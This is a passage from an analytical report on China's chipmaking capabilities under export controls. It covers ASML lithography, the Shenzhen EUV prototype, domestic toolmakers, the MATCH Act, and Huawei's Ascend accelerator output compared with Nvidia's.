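For now, Chinese factories depend on the machines ASML has already sold them and those it is still allowed to sell them. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales in 2018, and since 2023 Dutch rules have also required licences for the better immersion machines. China still imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. Dutch rules still let some Chinese factories buy the NXT:1980Di, an immersion model from 2015 that can make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning.

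China's share of ASML's system sales fell from about a third in 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second. TrendForce attributes the decline to the export restrictions and Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. Both probably contributed, but China's share would also fall if other customers bought more. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027, which suggests strong demand elsewhere.

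The machines already in China need spare parts and visits from ASML's engineers. The MATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would stop ASML from dealing with SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and Huawei. For immersion machines, the bill covers servicing as well as sales.

A servicing ban would probably hurt Chinese output sooner than any further limit on sales. Aishengna plans a total of about 25 machines by the end of 2027, about a seventh of the DUV machines that China imported in those four years alone. But the ban would also remove Chinese factories' main reason to avoid domestic machines. Factories have little to gain from helping Aishengna find faults while they can keep their ASML machines running, but they would have no better option if they were about to lose them. The bill could therefore reduce China's chip output for several years and shorten the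 time before China can do without ASML.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In early 2025, a team of former ASML engineers working on a secret project in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The account relies mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the team made the machine many times larger to get more power.

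The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. The Changchun institute had brought the light into the optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. The team had struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's, which take months to make.

The sources thought reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without insiders' knowledge of it. Recruiters especially sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. Since 2019 China has offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, who once headed light source technology at ASML, now leads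 a group at the Shanghai optics institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

Many of the parts were foreign too. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the buyer. It also used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each graduate's desk, and those who succeed earn a bonus. This may be a good way to learn how the machine works, but there are too few second-hand parts to supply a production line.

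The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes, which employ thousands of engineers on it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Teams work in isolation, and few people at Huawei know the scope of the effort. This secrecy makes sabotage and sanctions harder, but it probably slows the engineering, since a fault in the printed pattern can come from the laser, mirrors, stage or resist, and isolated teams may struggle to find the cause. At TSMC, by contrast, the manager responsible for EUV described his engineers and ASML's as "one team".

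SiCarrier has its own EUV project, code-named "Mount Everest". The Financial Times described it in 2025 as at an early stage, according to TrendForce. Outsiders do not seem to know how it relates to the Shenzhen machine.

The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. As of late October 2026, there was no report that it had produced a chip. That month Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign media that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He also promoted ways of making chips denser without finer lithography, which Huawei would need for several years in any case.

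### From a light source to a production machine

Another Chinese EUV project has been much more public. At a Shanghai industry fair in the autumn of 2026, Langdao Silex, a startup from a Tsinghua University laboratory, displayed an EUV light source but did not switch it on. Like ASML's, it makes light by firing a laser at droplets of metal. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% domestic components. Its staff said that even a low-power source would need three to five years to reach volume production, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*.

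Commercial EUV machines need roughly 500 watts, more than 30 times the output of Langdao's prototype. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure power at the glowing metal, while ASML measures it after a mirror has collected the light. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* makes this point and, with that caveat, compares Langdao's output to the roughly 10 watts from ASML's demonstration equipment in 2007.

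EUV machines need high laser power because most of their light never reaches the wafer. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70%. After ten mirrors, less than 3% of the light is left (0.7^10). If Chinese mirrors reflected 65%, only 1.3% would be left, and each wafer would take about twice as long to expose unless the laser power doubled.

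Besides producing strong light, the machine must run for long periods before it needs cleaning. The laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the debris can coat the nearest mirror. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that he would call the Chinese effort meaningful progress if the source had enough power, ran reliably and did not produce too much contamination. After that, the team would have to print a test pattern, align dozens of layers into a working chip, and then keep a machine running day and night in a customer's factory.

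ASML and its customers needed more than a decade for the last part:

| Step | ASML and its customers | China |
|---|---|---|
| Serious development begins | 1997 | 2015 or 2021 |
| First demonstration machines | 2006–2008 | early 2025 |
| First working test chip | 2008 | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 (insiders' estimate) |
| First full prototype for customers | 2010 | – |
| First machine for volume production ships | 2017 | – |
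| First commercial chips | 2019 | – |
| Commercial 5 nm chips | 2020 | – |

The Chinese dates in the first two rows follow AI Futures Project, which ranks the Shenzhen machine with ASML's demonstration machines. That ranking may overstate the Shenzhen machine's progress, since ASML dates its own first working prototype to 2001. In 2008, AMD and IBM used EUV to print only a single layer of a test chip, eleven years before the first commercial chips. At the same pace, a first Chinese chip in 2030 would mean commercial production in 2041, and at twice that pace around 2036. The insiders' date therefore does not really conflict with the much later dates of outside analysts, since they refer to different events.

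### How much faster China could be

AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast China's progress in two ways. The first adds the time the world's chip industry needed for EUV to the year China began. EUV took 23 years, from the American research consortium of 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020. China would therefore reach the same point in 2038 if it began in 2015, when Made in China 2025 adopted EUV as a goal, or in 2044 if it began in 2021, when Huawei took on a central role. The second method matches China's latest machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML needed from there.

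| Large-scale commercial use in China | From the start of development | From the latest machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The forecast's dates for immersion machines look somewhat late. Most of them count the years up to 2018, when TSMC began making 7 nm chips, but by then TSMC had needed a new process as well as a better lithography machine. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and only needs a domestic machine precise enough to run it. The forecast also came a month before the news about Aishengna, though a handful of untested machines should not change it much. The EUV dates are more convincing because ASML's delays came mostly from the machine itself. But all the dates are based on one company's history, so the narrow ranges suggest more certainty than there is.

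China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that tin works, so it doesn't have to repeat ASML's years with xenon. It can hire people who have built the machine, and hackers have broken into ASML more than once. Better AI could help with simulation and with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, though engineers would still have to test mirrors and resists physically. Money is also less of an obstacle. ASML had to convince its suppliers that EUV would be profitable, and its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company to keep development going. Chinese suppliers can count on state funding and on demand that could exceed 100 machines a year.

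China's disadvantages are mostly in the surrounding industry. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were already among the best in the world at their work before EUV, while many Chinese suppliers came out of universities and have sold little. SMIC has less experience than TSMC in tracing faults to their source, and export controls on other tools make it harder to run test wafers. A domestic machine would still depend on foreign suppliers if a single input were missing, such as EUV photoresist, which comes from Japan. Some Chinese scientists hope to replace the usual light source with a particle accelerator, and a Tsinghua group has reportedly received funding for a test site. That work is at an early stage, and China would still have to build the mirrors and the rest of the machine.

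Other forecasts vary widely. UBS thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely within a decade. In 2024, ASML's chief executive estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects China to have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, but ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years. ASML's estimates deserve some caution because a Chinese rival's machines would replace its own. Chinese announcements also deserve caution. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, notes that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that prototypes attract funding (The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*).

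China's first commercial EUV machine would add little computing power by itself. ASML has shipped hundreds of EUV machines, but it sold only tens a year at first. A Chinese maker that started in 2038 and built 40 a year would take until 2042 to install its first 200, and ASML would keep improving its machines in the meantime.

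## Other chipmaking tools, materials and design software

Besides lithography machines, a chip factory needs tools to deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. For some layers, it also needs tools that shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts electricity. Chinese companies sell products for all these steps, with very uneven success.

| Input | What it does | Foreign leaders | Chinese competitors | Localisation rate, 2025 |
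|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | removes film that the resist leaves uncovered | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura | 40%, together with deposition |
| Deposition | adds thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech | 40%, together with etching |
| Cleaning | washes off particles and residue | Screen, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research, Naura | – |
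| Ion implantation | shoots charged atoms into silicon | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Kingstone, Naura | – |
| Inspection and measurement | finds defects, checks sizes and alignment | KLA, Applied Materials | Skyverse, SiCarrier | – |
| Photoresist | takes the printed pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Red Avenue, Cornerstone | – |
| Design software | turns a circuit description into a layout | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Empyrean, Primarius | – |

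The localisation rate is the share of Chinese purchases that goes to Chinese suppliers. The 40% rate comes from CSIS, which gives no separate rates for the other rows. Cleaning is usually thought to be about as localised as etching, and inspection much less. Goujon and colleagues write that the United States and its partners have monopoly control over design software, advanced tools and materials such as photoresist. That is a fair description of the software, tools and materials needed for an AI accelerator, but it is too strong for simple photoresists and some older kinds of chip design, where Chinese suppliers have customers.

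Naura, a Beijing company, sells tools for nearly every chipmaking step except lithography. According to Goujon and colleagues, it overtook Tokyo Electron and KLA in the last quarter of 2025 to become the third-largest supplier of non-lithography tools in China.

### Why published rates differ

Estimates for the whole tool market are easier to find than estimates for single tools, but they conflict. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's October 2025 report on sales of chipmaking tools to China, put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 14% in 2023. CSIS puts it at 35% in 2025, while the broker Bernstein puts it at over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

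| Years | Chinese share | What the figure covers | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | 6% to 14% | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2021 to 2026 | under 10% to over 25% | chipmaking-tool sales in China | Bernstein, in Hindustan Times |
| 2026 | about 25% | what remains after foreign toolmakers' "roughly three quarters" | Goujon and colleagues |
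| 2024 to 2025 | 25% to 35% | Chinese-made tools' share of the market; value or units not stated | CSIS |

Growth rates provide a rough check. In the seven quarters after mid-2024, the China sales of the five largest foreign toolmakers shrank by about 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year, according to Goujon and colleagues. If Chinese companies had 25% of the market at the end of that period, and these ten companies are typical, their share at the start follows from running both growth rates backwards:

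Chinese sales: 25 ÷ 1.36^1.75 ≈ 14.6

foreign sales: 75 ÷ 0.97^1.75 ≈ 79.1

Chinese share in mid-2024: 14.6 ÷ (14.6 + 79.1) ≈ 16%

This fits the committee's 14% for 2023 much better than CSIS's 25% for 2024. CSIS may be leaving out lithography. If lithography accounts for a quarter of spending on tools, a company with 26% of the whole market has 35% of the rest (26 ÷ 0.75). Counting machines instead of spending would also raise the rate, because a cleaning tool costs far less than a lithography machine. Made in China 2025 had a target of 30%, so whether China met it depends on how the rate is defined, which few sources state.

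The calculation also suggests that foreign companies lost only about 40% of what Chinese companies gained. The rest came from growth in the market.

None of these rates is specific to AI chips. CSIS thinks the gains in etching and deposition probably reflect tools for older nodes. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces for two heating steps on SMIC's 28 nm lines. A factory making accelerators at 7 nm probably depends more on foreign tools than any of the averages suggest.

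### Why etching and cleaning moved first

A factory can try a new etching or cleaning tool at fairly low risk. It installs the tool at one undemanding step, runs some wafers through it and compares them with wafers from the old tool. If the new tool does well, the factory moves it to a harder step. A chip needs dozens of etching and cleaning steps of varying difficulty, so a young toolmaker can earn money from tools for the easy steps while it learns to make tools for the hard ones.

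The lithography controls have also increased demand for etching and cleaning tools, the kinds that Chinese companies make best. A factory without EUV machines relies on multiple patterning, which adds etching and cleaning steps.

The inspection market is harder to enter because the customer relies on the tool to find faults. While a factory's inspection tools will catch the bad wafers a poor etching tool produces, a poor inspection tool lets bad wafers through, and the factory may not find out until the finished chips fail weeks later. The obvious way to test a Chinese inspection tool is to compare its results with those from a KLA tool, and a factory that already owns KLA tools has little reason to switch.

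The physics is also unforgiving. Many inspection tools look for particles by the light they scatter, and for particles much smaller than the wavelength:

scattered light ∝ diameter⁶ ÷ wavelength⁴

A 20 nm particle scatters only 1/64 as much light as a 40 nm one. To detect it, an inspection tool needs brighter light at a shorter wavelength, better lenses and more sensitive detectors, and Chinese industry is weak in all of these. The tool also needs software that can tell a real defect from harmless roughness, which KLA has had decades to develop using customers' wafers.

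A rival can't learn how to make photoresist by analyzing the finished product. The mixture has to be extremely pure and identical from batch to batch. Its maker also has to tune it on the kind of lithography machine that will expose it, so a Chinese chemical company without regular time on an advanced ASML machine can hardly develop a resist for one. The financial reward is also small, since photoresist is a minor part of a chip factory's costs.

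### Foreign parts inside Chinese tools

A tool counts as Chinese in these statistics even if many of its parts come from abroad. An etching tool needs vacuum pumps, valves that meter gases in fractions of a second, and sensors that track pressure and temperature. A radio-frequency generator supplies the power that turns the gas into plasma, and a matching network keeps that power from reflecting back. An electrostatic chuck uses a voltage to hold the wafer flat. Most established suppliers of these parts are American, Japanese or European.

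If Chinese toolmakers had 35% of the market and spent 30% of their revenue on foreign parts (an invented figure), only about 25% of the money spent on tools would stay with Chinese suppliers (0.35 × 0.70). The bigger problem is that a toolmaker that can buy 95% of its parts at home still can't deliver a tool without the other 5%. Replacing one of those parts with a Chinese one is slow, as replacing a whole tool is, because the customer has to test the tool again. For example, a valve that closes slightly later changes how much gas reaches the wafer.

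Optics are the best-documented weakness. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese toolmakers lack lenses and mirrors like Zeiss's and have sought novel but less efficient substitutes. SiCarrier is trying to build the missing suppliers itself. The committee links it to ZETOP, which makes optical machinery, and to Cornerstone, which began producing chipmaking chemicals such as photoresists in 2022. SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion for a quarter stake in one subsidiary, so a lack of money is probably not holding it back. Fortune Precision acquired the same kind of know-how more quickly by taking over Compart, the Singapore maker of gas-flow components.

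The committee wants Washington to restrict exports of important chipmaking tool parts to China. This could hurt Chinese toolmakers more than a ban on finished tools, which would remove their foreign competitors. Restrictions on parts would also be harder to enforce, because valves and pumps are small, often have other industrial uses, and pass through distributors, while an EUV machine is the size of a bus and sold only by ASML.

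### What China can still buy

In a 2026 report on how China gets AI technology, the House Select Committee on the CCP calls it a "common misperception" that US controls on chipmaking tools are broad. There are two sets of controls. One applies to all of China but covers only about three dozen kinds of tools, those used solely for advanced chips. The other covers far more tools but applies only to certain buyers, mainly companies on the Entity List and factories known to make advanced chips.

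Many etching, deposition and inspection tools are useful for both old and new chips, so the controls on them apply only to certain buyers. Other Chinese factories can buy them without a licence, and may later use them for more advanced chips or pass them on. The 2026 report gives the example of Huali Microelectronics, which is reportedly preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai. Huali's factory was not on the Entity List, and by the time Washington and its allies agree that it is advanced, it may have all the tools it needs. Inspectors can't easily check where tools end up, because visits need Beijing's permission and can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security officers escort the inspectors.

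Factories in China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, 66% more than in 2022. That was 39% of the five companies' worldwide revenue. The 2026 report calls the same $38 billion China's total spending on foreign chipmaking equipment, but the figure leaves out smaller foreign toolmakers, includes servicing, and seems to include factories in China that belong to foreign companies. It is still the best figure available, because the toolmakers supplied the data themselves.

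The October 2025 report also shows how controls on specific buyers lag behind their purchases. Five companies on American restriction lists were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The sales were not necessarily illegal, and the committee alleges no violations. Three of the five companies, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were added to a list only in December 2024, after they had bought a lot of equipment.

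Allied rules also leave a gap. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to service tools in advanced Chinese factories, but no ally has restricted all tools and services for the listed companies in the same way. The committee found that the non-American toolmakers' revenue from such companies rose substantially as Washington tightened its rules. An American ban does little to hinder China if the order goes to a Japanese toolmaker or to ASML in the Netherlands instead, and the American company loses the sale.

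### The MATCH Act and its opponents

The committee's main remedy is the MATCH Act, the bill that would also restrict ASML's immersion machines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version put to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, gives American officials 240 days to persuade allies to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of 60 days. After that, the US government must apply its own rules to the allies' products. It could claim authority over any foreign tool that contains American content or chips made using American technology, which covers practically every modern tool. The Senate's version set a 150-day deadline, but Hindustan Times reported in December that allies would get eight months, so the House's deadline seems to have prevailed.

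The April text covers tools and parts that China does not yet make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. In principle, the restrictions would lapse for a tool once a Chinese company caught up, though the text names some categories that stay covered regardless. It also treats every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted facility, so Naura could lose access to foreign parts even for tools that make ordinary car chips. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, and the law would expire after five years.

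Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own chips without these machines and parts and probably won't be able to for years. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century, but the bill was not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that negotiators had softened the provisions on servicing, so toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The effect would depend on how many licences BIS grants, and a future administration could trade those licences away as this one traded away the Affiliates Rule.

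The Dutch government objects mainly on principle. Its foreign ministry calls rules that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), which quotes Politico. The prime minister and the trade minister have lobbied Washington, and the foreign minister said in Beijing in November that he was working to stop the bill. Germany has also objected, and the European Commission wants Congress to drop the bill. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complains of a double standard, since Washington would block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China. His complaint has merit because a licensed H200 adds to China's computing power immediately, whereas an etching tool does so only after a factory has learned to use it.

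Beijing has denounced the bill and two related ones as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The toolmakers earn much of their revenue in China. It provided up to 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% each of ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Arthur Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports that ASML expects China's share to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026. Opponents of the bill argue that this revenue pays for the research that keeps the toolmakers ahead. But ASML's previous chief executive, Peter Wennink, once said that if China were shut out, customers would build the factories elsewhere and the outlook for 2030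 would not change much. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar argument. If they were right, the toolmakers would lose revenue, but only temporarily.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines. The House committee replies that China already gives this the highest priority and that its toolmakers may be unable to absorb more state money. This reply is good on funding but weaker on the toolmakers' customers, who would lose their main reason to avoid domestic tools.

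### The design software ban of 2025

In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of chip design software to China. Synopsys stopped its sales there, according to an internal memo reported at the time. The administration lifted the restrictions in early July, little more than a month later. According to *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), China agreed in exchange to speed up rare earth shipments, which it had curtailed in response to Washington's earlier move.

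Design software is an unusually convenient chokepoint in such a dispute because a government can stop new licences, updates and technical support within days and restore them just as fast, with no factories to rebuild. For the same reason, a short ban does little lasting damage. Software already installed usually keeps working for a while, and a design team partway through a project of a year or more would have little reason to switch programs over a few weeks' interruption.

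Empyrean and Primarius, the best-known Chinese vendors, therefore had little time to win customers during the ban, and there is no good evidence that their sales changed much. Their products also didn't meet the needs of the customers most at risk. A Shenzhen industry analyst who writes as Fei Junzi pointed to progress in Chinese design tools for mature processes, but expected the United States to keep its lead in software for chips below 3 nm. A vendor can't close that gap alone, because it needs a foundry to share the details of its newest process, and the foundries with the newest processes are in Taiwan and South Korea.

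The ban may have a longer-term effect on buyers' expectations. Chinese chip designers now know they can lose access to their software at a few days' notice, which gives them good reason to pay for a domestic program as a backup. But they have also seen the ban end in a trade deal. This is close to what the engineer Xia Gang feared in 2018, that Chinese users would simply wait out a short ban. In 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese designers still depended on Western design software.

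## Huawei's AI chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei relies mainly on SMIC to manufacture its Ascend accelerators. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its densest layers with immersion DUV machines and multiple patterning.

SMIC's N+2 is a 7 nm process, and N+3, its most advanced process in mass production, is between 7 nm and 5 nm. Transistor density is a better guide than these labels. Epoch AI estimates that N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser than N+3, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead in density until 2030.

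Phones with N+3 chips are already on sale. Laboratories that took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone chip confirmed that it was made with N+3, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. The phone sales are weak evidence that accelerator yields are good, because phone chips are much smaller and Huawei can afford to discard many of them if the phone is expensive enough.

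SMIC does not disclose how many advanced wafers it can make. Its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, with 97.3% in use, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Advanced chips need 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the total equals about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month, mostly for older kinds of chips.

SMIC's record revenue that quarter is also a poor guide to accelerator production. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited AI-related demand, but his examples were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC can make most of these on older processes.

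### The Ascend line and Nvidia's chips

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, joins two dies, or pieces of silicon. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for "prefill", the stage when a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so slow memory matters less. The 950DT has faster memory for training models and generating answers. It was due in the last quarter of 2026, and a Shanghai cluster built for up to 1,024 of them opened in September, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

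The Huawei specifications in the table below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* and are converted to TPP. The 910C's TPP is inferred from Epoch AI's production estimates, which imply that the chip has about 79% of an H100's theoretical speed.

| Accelerator | Available | TPP | Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
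| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 140,000 | 22 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (plan) | 16,000 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 (plan) | 32,000 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (plan) | 56,000 | 14.4 |

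The 950DT has half the H200's TPP and 83% of its memory bandwidth. The 960DT would match the H200's arithmetic and double its bandwidth.

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese chips differ partly because the Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a late-2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, found a roughly fivefold gap when the 910C was Huawei's best chip. Epoch AI compares the B300 with the 950 and finds a nearly sevenfold gap.

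Both expected the gap to reach about 17 times in 2027, and Rubin's TPP is indeed 17.5 times the Ascend 950's. But in September 2026 Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. If it keeps to that date, the gap with Rubin will be about nine times. The 960PR would reduce the gap to about four times, but only for models that run on 4-bit numbers, and its memory would have about a ninth of Rubin's bandwidth. These dates are Huawei's own, and they don't indicate how many chips it can deliver.

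Real performance is harder to compare than specifications, but DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as the H100, according to McGuire, compared with 79% on paper. Software probably accounts for some of the difference, because Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

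Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since told customers that the 950DT will cost 60% more because components are scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch AI's $20,000 was the price before that increase, the 950DT would now offer less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

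Huawei's 910C system is also less energy-efficient than Nvidia's systems. Goujon and colleagues put the gap between it and the GB200 at 2.5-fold. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Multiplying the two figures suggests that Rubin does more than 13 times as much work per megawatt as the 910C system, though Nvidia's figure is a marketing claim and may apply only to favourable workloads.

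### Why the new chip is slower than the old one

Each 910C has two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres. Huawei reduced them to about 4 square centimetres for the 950, and Epoch AI thinks that yield was the likely reason. The simple defect model, yield = e^(−area × defect density), illustrates how much this helps. SMIC does not publish defect densities for its advanced processes, so the two used here are assumptions:

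| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 6.65 cm² die | Yield of a 4 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% |

A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. Ignoring waste at the edges, it holds 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 28 of the larger dies work, enough for 14 accelerators like the 910C. About 79 of the smaller dies work, enough for 40 accelerators like the 950:

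910C: 14 × 0.79 ≈ 11 H100s' worth of computing power per wafer

950: 40 × 0.51 ≈ 20 H100s' worth

Each wafer of the slower chip therefore provides nearly twice as much computing power. At 0.1 defects the advantage shrinks to about 40%. The real advantage could be smaller, because spare cores would help the larger die more than they do in this model, and the 950's newer process may have more defects.

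McGuire thinks the drop in speed may mean that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. The yield calculation fits that explanation, but it also makes the 950 look like a sensible design for a company that cannot get good wafers from TSMC.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers has an exact count. The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four:

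| Who made the estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| McGuire, median assumption | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high assumption | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire, who reports the first three estimates, deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000 chips for 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later arrived at the same number as its best estimate. Its figure for 2026 agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on how many chips Huawei expected to ship, but it comes from a model of memory supplies and involves a lot of guesswork about smuggling. Even if Huawei made 1.5 million chips in 2026, it would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

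The 2026 total includes about 1.07 million chips of the 950 family and 430,000 older 910Cs. At 40 working accelerators per wafer, the 950s would need about 27,000 wafers, or 2,250 a month. That is less than 0.5% of SMIC's total capacity, and would be less than 1% even if packaging ruined half the dies. SMIC's advanced lines are only a small part of that capacity and also make phone chips, but the calculation still supports Epoch AI's view that memory currently limits Ascend output more than logic wafers do.

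Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT output in 2026.

### Ascend chips made in Taiwan

Many of the Ascend chips that Huawei sold as Chinese contained silicon from TSMC. Sophgo, a little-known chip designer that Epoch AI describes as a shell company, ordered chips from TSMC that ended up in Huawei accelerators. Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo in 2024. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024.

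The two figures, $500 million and three million dies, are compatible. If a wafer costs $10,000 (an assumption), $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which have room for about 5.3 million dies of the size used in the 910C. Three million working dies would mean a yield of 57%, or somewhat more excluding the incomplete dies at the wafers' edges. That yield is plausible for TSMC.

Three million dies would also go a long way. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and 610,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025. If packaging ruins one chip in five, the stock needed for them is:

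(300,000 + 2 × 610,000) ÷ 0.8 = 1.9 million dies

The 430,000 910Cs of 2026 would take another 1.1 million dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every 910-series chip in Epoch AI's estimates through 2026, though they probably did not, because Huawei also made accelerators earlier in 2024 and SMIC must have supplied some of the dies. But a teardown found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C.

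Chinese output up to 2025 is a poor measure of what Chinese factories could do. The 800,000 Ascends don't show that SMIC had overcome the controls, because most of their silicon may have been Taiwanese. In 2026, the 950 family needs over 2 million good dies, which Huawei has to get mainly from SMIC. Output of domestic dies may therefore have grown much faster than the rise from 800,000 to 1.5 million accelerators suggests.

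### Linking more chips together

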